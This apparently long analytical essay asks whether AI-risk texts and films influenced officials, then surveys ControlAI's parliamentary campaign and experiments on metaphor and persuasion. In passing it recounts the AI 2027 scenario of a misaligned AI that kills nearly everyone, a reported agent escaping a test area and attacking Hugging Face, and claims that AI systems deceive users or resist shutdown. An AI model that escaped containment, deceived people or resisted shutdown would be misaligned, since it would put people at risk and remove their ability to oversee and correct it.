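The evidence that the commissioners borrowed from Aschenbrenner is weak. If they did, they took his idea of a race and left out much of what he feared about it. Their recommendation is not quite a government decision, because the commission can only advise and Congress did not set up the programme.

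### A vice president reads "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a fictional scenario told month by month. A leading American company uses AI to automate its own research, China steals one of its models, and the company finds evidence that its newest system is misaligned. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and people stay in control. In the other, it races on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

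Kokotajlo discussed the scenario on Ross Douthat's New York Times podcast in May 2025. Vice President JD Vance appeared on the same podcast the following week and, when discussing AI, said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't give the title, but he almost certainly meant the scenario. He also said he was worried. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause.

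Three months earlier, in Paris, Vance had said that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". His tone may have changed because the scenario had unsettled him, or because he was now speaking to a thoughtful interviewer rather than a summit of regulators.

Officials seldom say as plainly as Vance did that they have read a text, but his statement is weak evidence that the scenario influenced a decision. He is not known to have made any decision because of it. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. It did call for research on interpretability and control, in line with the scenario's concerns, but the government had received more than 10,000 public comments on the plan, and many groups had asked for such research. Vance's worry about China also seems to have limited the scenario's influence. The race with China drives the worse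 of the scenario's endings, but Vance cited it as a reason to doubt that a pause was possible.

### Two films at Camp David

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. In the film, a teenager looking for unreleased video games breaks into a military computer over a telephone line. The computer treats nuclear war as another game and nearly starts a real war.

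The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed what happened next in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. At a White House meeting the following Wednesday, Reagan described the plot to officials and members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". Government departments spent the next year or so exchanging studies and memos, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government telephone and computer systems.

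There were other reasons for such a directive, and one would probably have come eventually. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned about break-ins as early as 1967, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had been running a computer security centre since 1981. In the summer of 1983 the press reported that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

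Even so, this is the only strong evidence of influence in these cases. Kaplan's account rests partly on interviews decades after the events, but it identifies who asked the question, who answered it and what work followed. Reagan would have had little reason to ask Vessey that question that week if he hadn't seen the film. The film's effect on when the White House took up the problem is clearer than its effect on what the White House decided. The directive gave the NSA a leading role in protecting civilian government computers, which has nothing to do with the plot, and Congress largely reversed that arrangement in 1987.

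Ware had also advised the screenwriters. His warning had circulated in technical reports for 16 years before a thriller brought it to a president's attention, which is roughly what people who write stories about AI risk hope to achieve. But Reagan's officials addressed only the danger of someone breaking into a computer, as the boy does in the film. The directive doesn't cover the film's other danger, a machine that can't tell a game from a war.

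In the summer or autumn of 2023, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Reed later told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to tell the government about the safety tests of their most powerful models.

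The evidence that the film influenced Biden's AI policy is weak, and the dates make such an influence less likely. Biden dropped in on a meeting with AI company heads in May and met researchers in San Francisco in June. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies and said that it was already developing an executive order. Reed's remark is consistent with this timeline, since he said only that the film added to Biden's worries, but headlines overstated his remark. Unlike Reagan, Biden is not known to have asked anyone to do anything after watching.

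| Text and decision | Did the official meet it? | Did they say it mattered? | Main rival explanation | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's essay and his appointment | Almost certainly | Not in public | His record as an investor and writer on AI | Suggestive |
| "God-like AI" at a Senate forum | Somebody there knew the phrase | No | Similar phrases already in use; no known decision | Weak |
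| Center for AI Safety statement and the Bletchley summit | Yes | Yes | Sunak's earlier meeting with company heads | Suggestive |
| *Situational Awareness* and the commission's proposal | Not shown | No | A common comparison and a commission devoted to China | Weak |
| *AI 2027* and JD Vance | Yes, by his own account | He said he was worried | No known decision to explain | Weak |
| *WarGames* and the 1984 directive | Yes | Yes, by asking Vessey about it | Work already under way at the NSA | Strong |
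| *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's order | Yes | An aide did | The order was already in preparation | Weak |

An official's praise for a text is poor evidence of its influence. Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement word for word, but his concern predated it. The best evidence is a question that Reagan asked someone who had to answer it. Historians may find similar exchanges about AI once governments open their files, which could raise some of the weak grades.

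The known cases are also biased toward successes. Journalists report that a president watched a film if a decision followed, but rarely if none did. Vance's reading of *AI 2027* is the closest example here to a recorded failure, and we know of it only because an interviewer asked.

### "Super Intelligence" by order

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for all artificial intelligence, though Bostrom had far more capable systems in mind. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) reproduces the clause under which the executive branch will not "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

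The term "superintelligence" has reached the top of a government, but there is little sign that the warning came with it. Trump announced at the United Nations on 22 September that he was renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) quotes his explanation that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (AFP, in The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he also said the new term "sounds much better". Walker found it unclear whether he meant to refer to the existing concept, and the White House did not immediately reply when Axios asked.

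A better clue is that Trump had polled his followers on Truth Social about what to call AI, and "superior intelligence" won at least one poll. Someone who wanted Bostrom's concept would have had no reason to offer that choice, so Trump seems to have been looking for a flattering name.

The most likely motive is political. Walker links the rebranding to protests over data centres and fears about jobs, and reports that Trump's advisers had warned him that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), also described a rebranding "amid calls to rein in its development". In the same UN speech, Trump compared people who say AI will kill everyone to people who had predicted disaster from global warming, and promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in".

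The order is weak evidence that the warnings about superintelligence persuaded the president. The warnings may have influenced him in the opposite direction, by helping to give AI a bad name and so giving him a reason to change it.

*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", which includes spam filters. The mention of human-defined objectives is particularly odd given the older meaning of "superintelligence", because much of the fear about superintelligence concerns objectives that no human defined.

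The text of the order makes a stronger claim than its definition. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a passage saying that today's most advanced systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". In *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (2026), the linguist Tony Thorne prints the replies of two chatbots he asked which term they preferred. ChatGPT's reply included the objection that calling AI superintelligence can make a prediction "sound like a description of an existing reality". That is a fair criticism of the passage, because a reader who knows only the older meaning could take the order as an announcement that superintelligence has arrived.

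Hogarth had also renamed the technology to make it sound more impressive, but he hoped people who grasped its power would want to slow down. Trump chose a grander name so that people would be prouder of AI and less inclined to restrain it. A name that conveys power works for both purposes, much as comparing AI to a god reassured some of the Americans who made the comparison.

Federal agencies have only partly complied. Giella found that a State Department page describes an economic security agreement as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. In an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence for science, six of the 12 projects from one office have "AI" in their names. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI"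 only for frontier language models at or close to superintelligence, which is nearly the term's original meaning.

A term with two official meanings causes practical trouble. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?*, a September 2026 analysis for privacy professionals, that organizations will have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. The difficulty is greater for anyone who wants to restrict superintelligence. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban it, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could hardly keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Both used the word in the older sense. The order's definition is broad enough to include spam filters, so under that definition the ban Sanders called for would cover them too.

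Researchers often measure the spread of an idea by counting how often a word appears, but the order also makes that count unreliable for "superintelligence". The word's use in American government documents will rise steeply after September 2026, and nearly all of the rise will come from officials following an instruction. To find out whether the idea has spread, a researcher now has to read each document and work out which meaning its writer intended.

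The official meaning of Super Intelligence could still change. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. A narrow definition, limited to systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks, would bring the official meaning back towards Bostrom's. If Congress instead wrote the order's broad definition into law, legislators who wanted to regulate superintelligence in his sense would need another word for it.

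## Approaches to legislators: a field experiment and a campaign's records

Case histories such as Sunak's and Reagan's cannot show what the official would have done without the statement or the film. Researchers can better estimate a message's effect by randomly assigning legislators different messages and comparing the responses, as two political scientists did in 2021 with messages about AI. Since 2024 the campaign group ControlAI has also counted the British legislators it has briefed and those who have signed its warning about superintelligence. Its records concern the risk of extinction, which the experiment did not cover, but ControlAI did not choose at random which legislators to brief.

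### Stories and facts by email

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether a story gets legislators' attention as effectively as expert information does, even on a subject as technical as AI. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, sending each office one of six emails at random.

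| Type of email | Competition version | Ethics version |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Growing rivalry between the United States and China | The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition |
| Expert information | Facts and a fact sheet on economic and geopolitical effects | Facts and a fact sheet on social and ethical effects |
| Control | Background on the think tank and a link to its website | Background on the think tank and a link to its website |

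The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers counted clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance. They had published their analysis plan in advance.

Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. The researchers concluded that the two worked equally well, so the gap is not evidence that stories are better. The ethics emails did as well as the competition emails with legislators of both parties, although members of Congress mostly talk about AI as a race with China.

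Schiff and Schiff also described the experiment in an article for the London School of Economics, where they put the effect of stories at 30%. Neither the article nor the paper's abstract gives the share of offices that responded, so readers can't tell from them how large the effect was in practice. An increase of 34% could mean that 4 offices in 100 responded instead of 3, or 40 instead of 30. In the first case, an advocate would have to send stories to 100 offices to get one more response.

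The experiment measured interest, not persuasion, although the article calls stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information. A legislator can click on a link and disagree with what it leads to, and in many offices it was probably an aide who clicked. The control email also gave recipients less to be curious about, since a think tank's website is less interesting than a wrongful arrest. Some of the increase may therefore have come from offering any material about AI at all.

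These emails also differed greatly from a warning about extinction. Both stories were about things already happening, and neither was an analogy or a thought experiment. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so few legislators would have used a chatbot that could write a speech. Both the stories and the facts drew significantly more engagement from offices in states without any AI laws. Many states have passed such laws since, so the same emails might well draw less engagement today.

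State legislatures range from bodies that sit for about one month a year to well-staffed ones that work all year. The researchers noticed that legislators in the better-resourced ones engaged much more, so the legislators who most needed outside information were among the hardest to reach.

### Do stories change legislators' minds?

A story that gets a legislator's attention may still fail to win their support. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of state legislators about childcare. The researchers began inviting 7,387 legislators in August 2019. After eight reminder emails and three rounds of phone calls, they had 623 usable responses, about 8% of those invited.

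They randomly divided these legislators into four groups. One group read nothing. Another read a 521-word argument that the state should subsidize childcare, pay for more places and improve training and wages for staff. A third read a 671-word story that made the same case through Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver struggling to find affordable care for their two children. The last group read the argument and a shortened version of the story.

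The story did not raise support for the policies. Legislators who had read it said they were less likely to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask a staffer for a briefing paper, scoring 0.36 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who had read nothing (p = .044). They also agreed more strongly with arguments against the policies. The story reduced agreement with the arguments in favour more among Republicans than among Democrats.

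The evidence that the story did harm is not strong, because the researchers tested several outcomes and this p-value is just below the usual threshold of .05. There is better evidence that the story didn't help. Its estimated effect on support was slightly negative, so it is unlikely that there was a benefit the survey was too small to detect.

The same messages had worked on the general public that autumn. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators were harder to move because most of their legislatures had recently debated childcare, so they had voting records and party positions to defend. Legislators also use stories to promote their own policies, which may make them suspicious of other people's stories. AI was a newer subject in 2021, which might explain why stories did better in the email experiment. But the two experiments also measured different things. The story of Alisha and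 Jason might have attracted plenty of clicks, or the story of Robert Williams might have left opinions on facial recognition unchanged.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) measured what legislators did rather than what they said they would do. Adam Zelizer worked for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in a Southern state. He told the Niskanen Center that he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four of the bills chosen at random. He could then compare support for the bills a legislator had been briefed on with support for the rest.

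Legislators were 60% more likely to add their names to a bill as cosponsors if Zelizer had briefed them on it. The briefing on one bill pointed out a drafting flaw. Legislators who heard about the flaw were less likely to cosponsor that bill or vote for it, so they were responding to what they learned and not just to a visitor's attention.

Zelizer's briefings made legislators who were already inclined to support a bill more likely to do so, but did not persuade those who were unlikely to support it. The briefings contained technical, nonpartisan research from a staffer who worked for the legislators' own group. Legislators have less reason to trust a campaigner who arrives with a warning and a request.

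### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians look rather like Zelizer's briefings, but without random assignment. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the first of these meetings. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, met over 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

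About 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staffer told her it was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She had started by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but that was slow, and writing to strangers worked better than she expected. At the meetings she asked parliamentarians to publicly support a campaign statement, and one in three did.

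García Martínez's sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, updates the campaign's count to February 2026. An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author extends it to May. The July figure comes from a Fortune article, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, in which Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who is leading the campaign.

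| Date | Meetings so far | Supporters so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians briefed | About 1 in 3 of those briefed |
| December 2025 | Not given | Over 100 |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, 14 of them with staff only | Over 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 | 125 |
| 30 July 2026 | Not given | More than 125 |

García Martínez recalls that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, because they had the most to lose by going first. The number of supporters then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which they began to introduce her to colleagues and the campaign started to spread by itself. Her account is plausible, since *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) treats cues from colleagues, staff briefings and group discussions as three common sources of information that affect legislators' positions.

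In early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster". Sign-ups did speed up in 2025, but then they seem to have slowed down. Roughly 25 parliamentarians had signed by mid-May 2025, about 75 more signed in the next seven months, and only about 25 more signed in the five months after that. Perhaps the most willing parliamentarians had already signed. ControlAI had also begun to put more of its effort into a ban on superintelligence, so it may have cared less about collecting names.

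### Famous names and repeatable lines

García Martínez starts by quoting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and handing over the list of people who signed it, rather than by describing how AI could kill people. If she simply says that AI poses an extinction risk, she explains, the listener asks how, and she lacks the authority to make the case on her own. Talking immediately about an AI that escapes its makers can also seem "abrupt".

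She points out Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies, then watches the parliamentarian read down the page. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She explains what worries these people only after this. If a parliamentarian suspects that company heads are exaggerating AI's power to attract investors, she replies that scientists with no company to promote have given the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

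Other campaign material follows the same order. *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of ControlAI's website, opens with "Top experts say". *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, an undated script for a half-hour meeting, sets aside minutes 2 to 7 for who is concerned and then turns to the key concepts.

Once a parliamentarian is listening, García Martínez recommends giving them short lines they can repeat to others. Her first example is "AI is grown, not built." A parliamentarian who backs a campaign will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues, and it isn't enough to say that the campaigners were persuasive. They may forget a dense technical argument by the evening, even if it convinced them during the meeting.

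She uses the phrase to contrast AI with software that engineers write line by line, and backs it up with Dario Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. In her second post she recalls that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down. This point is closer to inner alignment failure than anything Beall or Baroness Foster said when they used the image of growing.

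Another line is that developers are building "not only tools" but also agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little human instruction. This directly challenges the most popular reassuring picture of AI, that it is just a tool. It might suit legislators better than comparing AI to a monster, since they would only have to correct a familiar idea rather than imagine a strange one.

García Martínez is warier of longer analogies. She does compare AI to bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must prove they are safe before the public uses them, and says parliamentarians usually understand the point. But the conversation can drift to bridges, and she may have only 45 minutes.

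Comparisons with familiar regulations may be easier to keep short. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* suggests saying that a restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer. When Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, backed a ban on superintelligence, he complained that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Nobody has shown that he got this from a briefing, and campaigners in other industries have long known that such comparisons also work well as arguments against regulation. But Casar's line is the kind García Martínez has in mind, because it takes five seconds to say and requires no knowledge of AI.

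All of this is one adviser's judgement, based on watching when parliamentarians took notes or lost interest. She kept about 80% of her pitch constant and experimented with the rest. This is a sensible way to improve a pitch, but it can't separate the effect of the names from the effect of the lines, because nearly everyone heard both from the same friendly person in the same order.

Zelizer's results offer some indirect support for putting the names first. They were consistent with a theory that legislators trust groups of experts whose members differ in ideology and party. The signatories of the 2023 statement differ in another relevant way, since some profit from AI and others don't. However, Zelizer did not test a list of names.

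### What a signature means

The ControlAI statement has three parts. The first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The second praises specialized AI and warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. The third asks the government to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

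Staffers and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than a hundred parliamentarians signed a statement that used it. This is one of the more solid findings in the records, because the prediction was clear and each signature contradicted it. However, the statement's wording makes it easier to sign. The only sentence that mentions extinction reports what other people have said, so a parliamentarian can sign without holding any view on the matter. The demand at the end is also mild for a Labour MP, who is asking a Labour government to do what it had promised.

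The statement also omits the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war from the experts' sentence, as Lord Fairfax did in the Lords. The website instead makes the comparison stronger, describing an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The experts had only asked for the two dangers to rank alongside each other as priorities, which is not quite the same claim.

People can also sign the campaign's statement for different reasons, whether they think AI will probably kill everyone or mainly want Britain to have more of it. Berger told Fortune that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, but she first raised Britain's dependence on American and Chinese models. For her, success would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI as well as official recognition of the threat.

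### One in three of whom?

The campaign had no control group, so the one-in-three figure can't show how many parliamentarians would have signed without a briefing. Those who spent 45 minutes hearing about the dangers of AI were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the emails. García Martínez's persistence brought in some who might otherwise have said no, but she doesn't say how many people she wrote to. If, for example, she wrote to 700 people to get 70 meetings, about one in 30 of those she wrote to signed.

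By May 2026 the rate had risen to about 48.5%, according to lgonza, who counts only politicians who did not yet support the campaign when they met ControlAI. ControlAI may have improved its pitch, but by then many meetings came through colleagues who had already signed, and people who accept an introduction from a supporter are likely to be sympathetic.

The new rate suggests that many supporters signed for reasons other than a briefing. If each of the 160 or so meetings had been with a different undecided politician, a 48.5% rate would have produced about 78 signatures, well short of 125. The gap would be smaller if many meetings included several politicians. The rate also excludes politicians who signed by email or in person before the meeting started. ControlAI has a web tool for writing to politicians, and lgonza estimates that emails from members of the public brought in five to ten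 supporters by themselves.

García Martínez concedes that events helped, though the events had little to do with what she told parliamentarians about superintelligence. Sexualized deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate, and the pace of AI development made the issue feel more urgent.

ControlAI could have got much better evidence with little extra effort by approaching parliamentarians in random order. It wanted to reach as many as possible but could not brief them all at once, so some had to wait anyway. After six months, it could have compared the number of supporters among those it had approached with the number among those still waiting. Counting everyone it approached, including people who never replied, would have avoided bias from differences between those who accept a meeting and those who don't. Support spreading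 from one colleague to another would have blurred the comparison, but it would still have been far more informative than a success rate.

The campaign could have tested its pitch in a similar way, by tossing a coin before each meeting to decide whether to start with the signatories or with "AI is grown, not built". With 140 briefings, such a test could have detected only a large difference, but García Martínez's account implies that the difference is large.

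### The comparison with other campaigns

ControlAI's campaign had no control group, so the next best test is a comparison with other campaigns. When lgonza and the co-author compared it with eight British campaigns, they concluded that it was "at or near the top" for speed of recruitment, with fewer staff and contacts than the others. They estimated that about three people worked directly on British parliamentarians.

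Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. The writers disclose all this and invite criticism. They also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. Their figures are useful, but several of their choices favour the campaign.

Six of the nine campaigns asked legislators or councillors to put their names to something. The monthly rates below are calculated from the assessment's totals.

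| Campaign | What they signed | Names | Time | Names per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A statement on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| Zero Hour | Support for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge | Support for a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | A motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
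| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Open letters against climate policies | About 50 MPs | About 3 years | 1.4 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | An online pledge | 1,152 councillors | About 2 months | 576 |

The other three are hard to compare. The Conservative Environment Network counted members over 15 years and Results UK over 40, while Greenpeace collected pledges from voters.

The assessment dates ControlAI's campaign from December 2024, although García Martínez writes that the briefings and requests for support began that September and became systematic in November. Counting from September, the campaign took 20 months and gained about 6.3 names a month, a fifth fewer than counting from December. That is still faster than Zero Hour, the closest match according to the assessment.

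ControlAI's campaign looks slower than the People's Pledge if only MPs are counted. Its 125 supporters include 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. ControlAI had signed up about 46 MPs in 16 to 20 months, while the People's Pledge got 87 in a year. The writers reply, fairly, that the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days.

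They rate ControlAI's request as "high" commitment, the same as Zero Hour's. But their example of high commitment is publicly backing specific legislation, as Zero Hour's supporters did, and ControlAI's statement names no bill. They rate the Big Ask lower because MPs signed an early day motion, a statement that Parliament hardly ever debates. Signing ControlAI's statement is not very different in practice.

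The writers also treat the issue's newness as a handicap, since hardly any legislator in the world had signed a warning about extinction from AI when the campaign began. But new issues can be easier. Schiff and Schiff got more engagement from states that had not legislated on AI, and Winett and colleagues suspected that legislators resisted the childcare story because they had already taken sides. A British MP in 2024 had no voting record on superintelligence to defend and no organized group of constituents who wanted it built.

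On the other hand, all eight comparison campaigns are well known and fairly successful, so ControlAI would probably have looked better against an average campaign. It seems to have recruited supporters quickly for a team of its size. The comparison can't show why, and a small team with good manners and a persistent adviser might have done as well with a different message.

### Alex Sobel's bill

ControlAI values signatures mainly as a step towards legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and it would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

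On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI drew up the bill, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. It would ban the development of AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Violators could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide agreement. The definition depends on what a system could do to people in authority, so the ban would not affect spam filters, unlike Trump's order later that month.

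Sobel used some of the campaign's language in his speech and added his own images. He said a superintelligent AI "would not be a tool" but "an entity in its own right". He compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. Parliament can object to a hostile power more easily than to a badly specified objective, and sovereignty appeals to many MPs who have no opinion on AI.

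ControlAI wrote the bill, which is strong evidence of its influence, but not evidence that any particular analogy or thought experiment persuaded Sobel. The news had already given legislators reason to fear losing control of AI. In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a test area and attacked the start-up Hugging Face. The incident also prompted an American bill for an AI "kill switch", and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu lists ControlAI as a supporter of that bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes the British bill and a planned American one to growing fears of powerful systems escaping human control.

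A week after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their letter went further than the original statement because it named a bill and a ban. ControlAI had 93 supporters in Westminster in May, so if most of the letter's signatories came from that group, the campaign kept most of its support when it asked for more. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without the government's help.

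ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, and technology companies on ministers. Using official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, while ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for technology, industry had 8.7 times as many meetings as everyone else, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

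The writers warn against reading too much into these numbers. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, and a meeting with a minister differs from a briefing for a backbencher. The total is a minimum, because the disclosures leave out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers. They also give little idea of what anyone said, so readers cannot tell whether ministers heard AI described as a tool, a race or a new industrial revolution, or whether the meetings were mostly about electricity.

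## Experiments on what metaphors, warnings and stories do to public opinion

Legislators rarely agree to take part in experiments, so most of what researchers know about persuasion comes from students and paid online survey takers. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned them to read about AI risk with or without the paperclip maximizer. The closest evidence on how a single comparison affects opinions is about crime, and researchers have disagreed about it for more than a decade.

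### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison, and asked what the city should do. Half of the students read a version that called crime a wild beast preying on the city, and the rest read one with the same crime figures that called it a virus infecting the city. Most students in both groups proposed enforcement, such as hiring police or building jails, but the share was higher in the beast group (74%) than in the virus group (56%). The others mostly proposed social reforms such as better schools.

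Few students noticed the metaphor's influence. When the researchers asked them to underline the part of the report that had affected their answer most, only 3% underlined the metaphor, and most underlined the statistics.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four variations online.

| Experiment | Where "beast" or "virus" appeared | Favoured enforcement after "beast" | Favoured enforcement after "virus" |
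|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In phrases throughout the report | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | Once, in the opening sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | In a separate task before the report | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | Once, in the opening sentence | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | Once, in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

(In the last two experiments, participants chose which part of the problem to investigate, and the figures show how many chose police or prisons.)

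In the third experiment, participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. The difference between the groups disappeared, so a word that merely brings cages or vaccines to mind isn't enough to produce it. The fifth result suggests that a metaphor has to come early, so that readers can fit the later facts to it.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted that one word had changed people's answers. The rest of the crime report mentioned "defense systems" that had weakened and a city that had "succumbed", which suits an animal attack or an infection. The researchers therefore wrote versions without these supporting metaphors, and added a report that began "Crime is a problem" because the original experiments had no neutral version. They ran one experiment in the Netherlands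 and three in the United States, and none showed an effect of the metaphor. In the last and largest, with more than 1,000 people, 53% of the beast group, 55% of the virus group and 56% of the "problem" group put an enforcement policy first.

They did find that reading about crime made people more supportive of enforcement, whichever version they read. Likewise, if an experiment on AI only compared people's views before and after they read a vivid warning, researchers could mistake the effect of reading about the subject for an effect of the imagery.

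Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion had changed. In their earlier survey, 35 people had rated a neighbourhood watch programme, one of the five policies on offer, as leaning towards enforcement, but in 2014 a new group of 242 people rated it as leaning towards reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, the metaphor had an effect in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment. This is a reasonable correction, but choosing a new way to count after someone has reported no effect makes it easier to find one. Their better reply was a new experiment in which 521 people chose only between street patrols and education, and the metaphor again had an effect.

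In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) found the expected difference among 115 people, but only after setting aside the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. Under the original scoring, the difference was not significant. The positive result also came from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction (p = .034).

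Studies that pool many experiments find that metaphors persuade, but usually only slightly. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* found an average correlation of r = .07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and attitude change. Squaring that correlation shows that metaphor accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in attitudes. The correlation rose to .42 when a single new metaphor came early in a message and described something familiar. That figure is probably too high, because searching for the best combination of conditions usually turns up one that overstates the effect. AI-risk analogies also fail the last condition with many audiences, because people use them when AI is unfamiliar.

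In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) pooled experiments on political messages and found that metaphors changed beliefs and attitudes, and that metaphorical concepts had larger effects than metaphorical words. Burgers had also worked on the failed replication, so this result does not come from people committed to the original finding. The larger effect of concepts suggests that the experiments with "beast" and "virus" may understate the effect of a longer scenario such as the paperclip maximizer, which has a cause and an ending.

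### Humanlike wording and a "Doomsday" packet

Critics often object to words that make AI sound human, such as "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change what readers believe. They recruited Americans online and analysed 815 responses, after excluding people who did badly on a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

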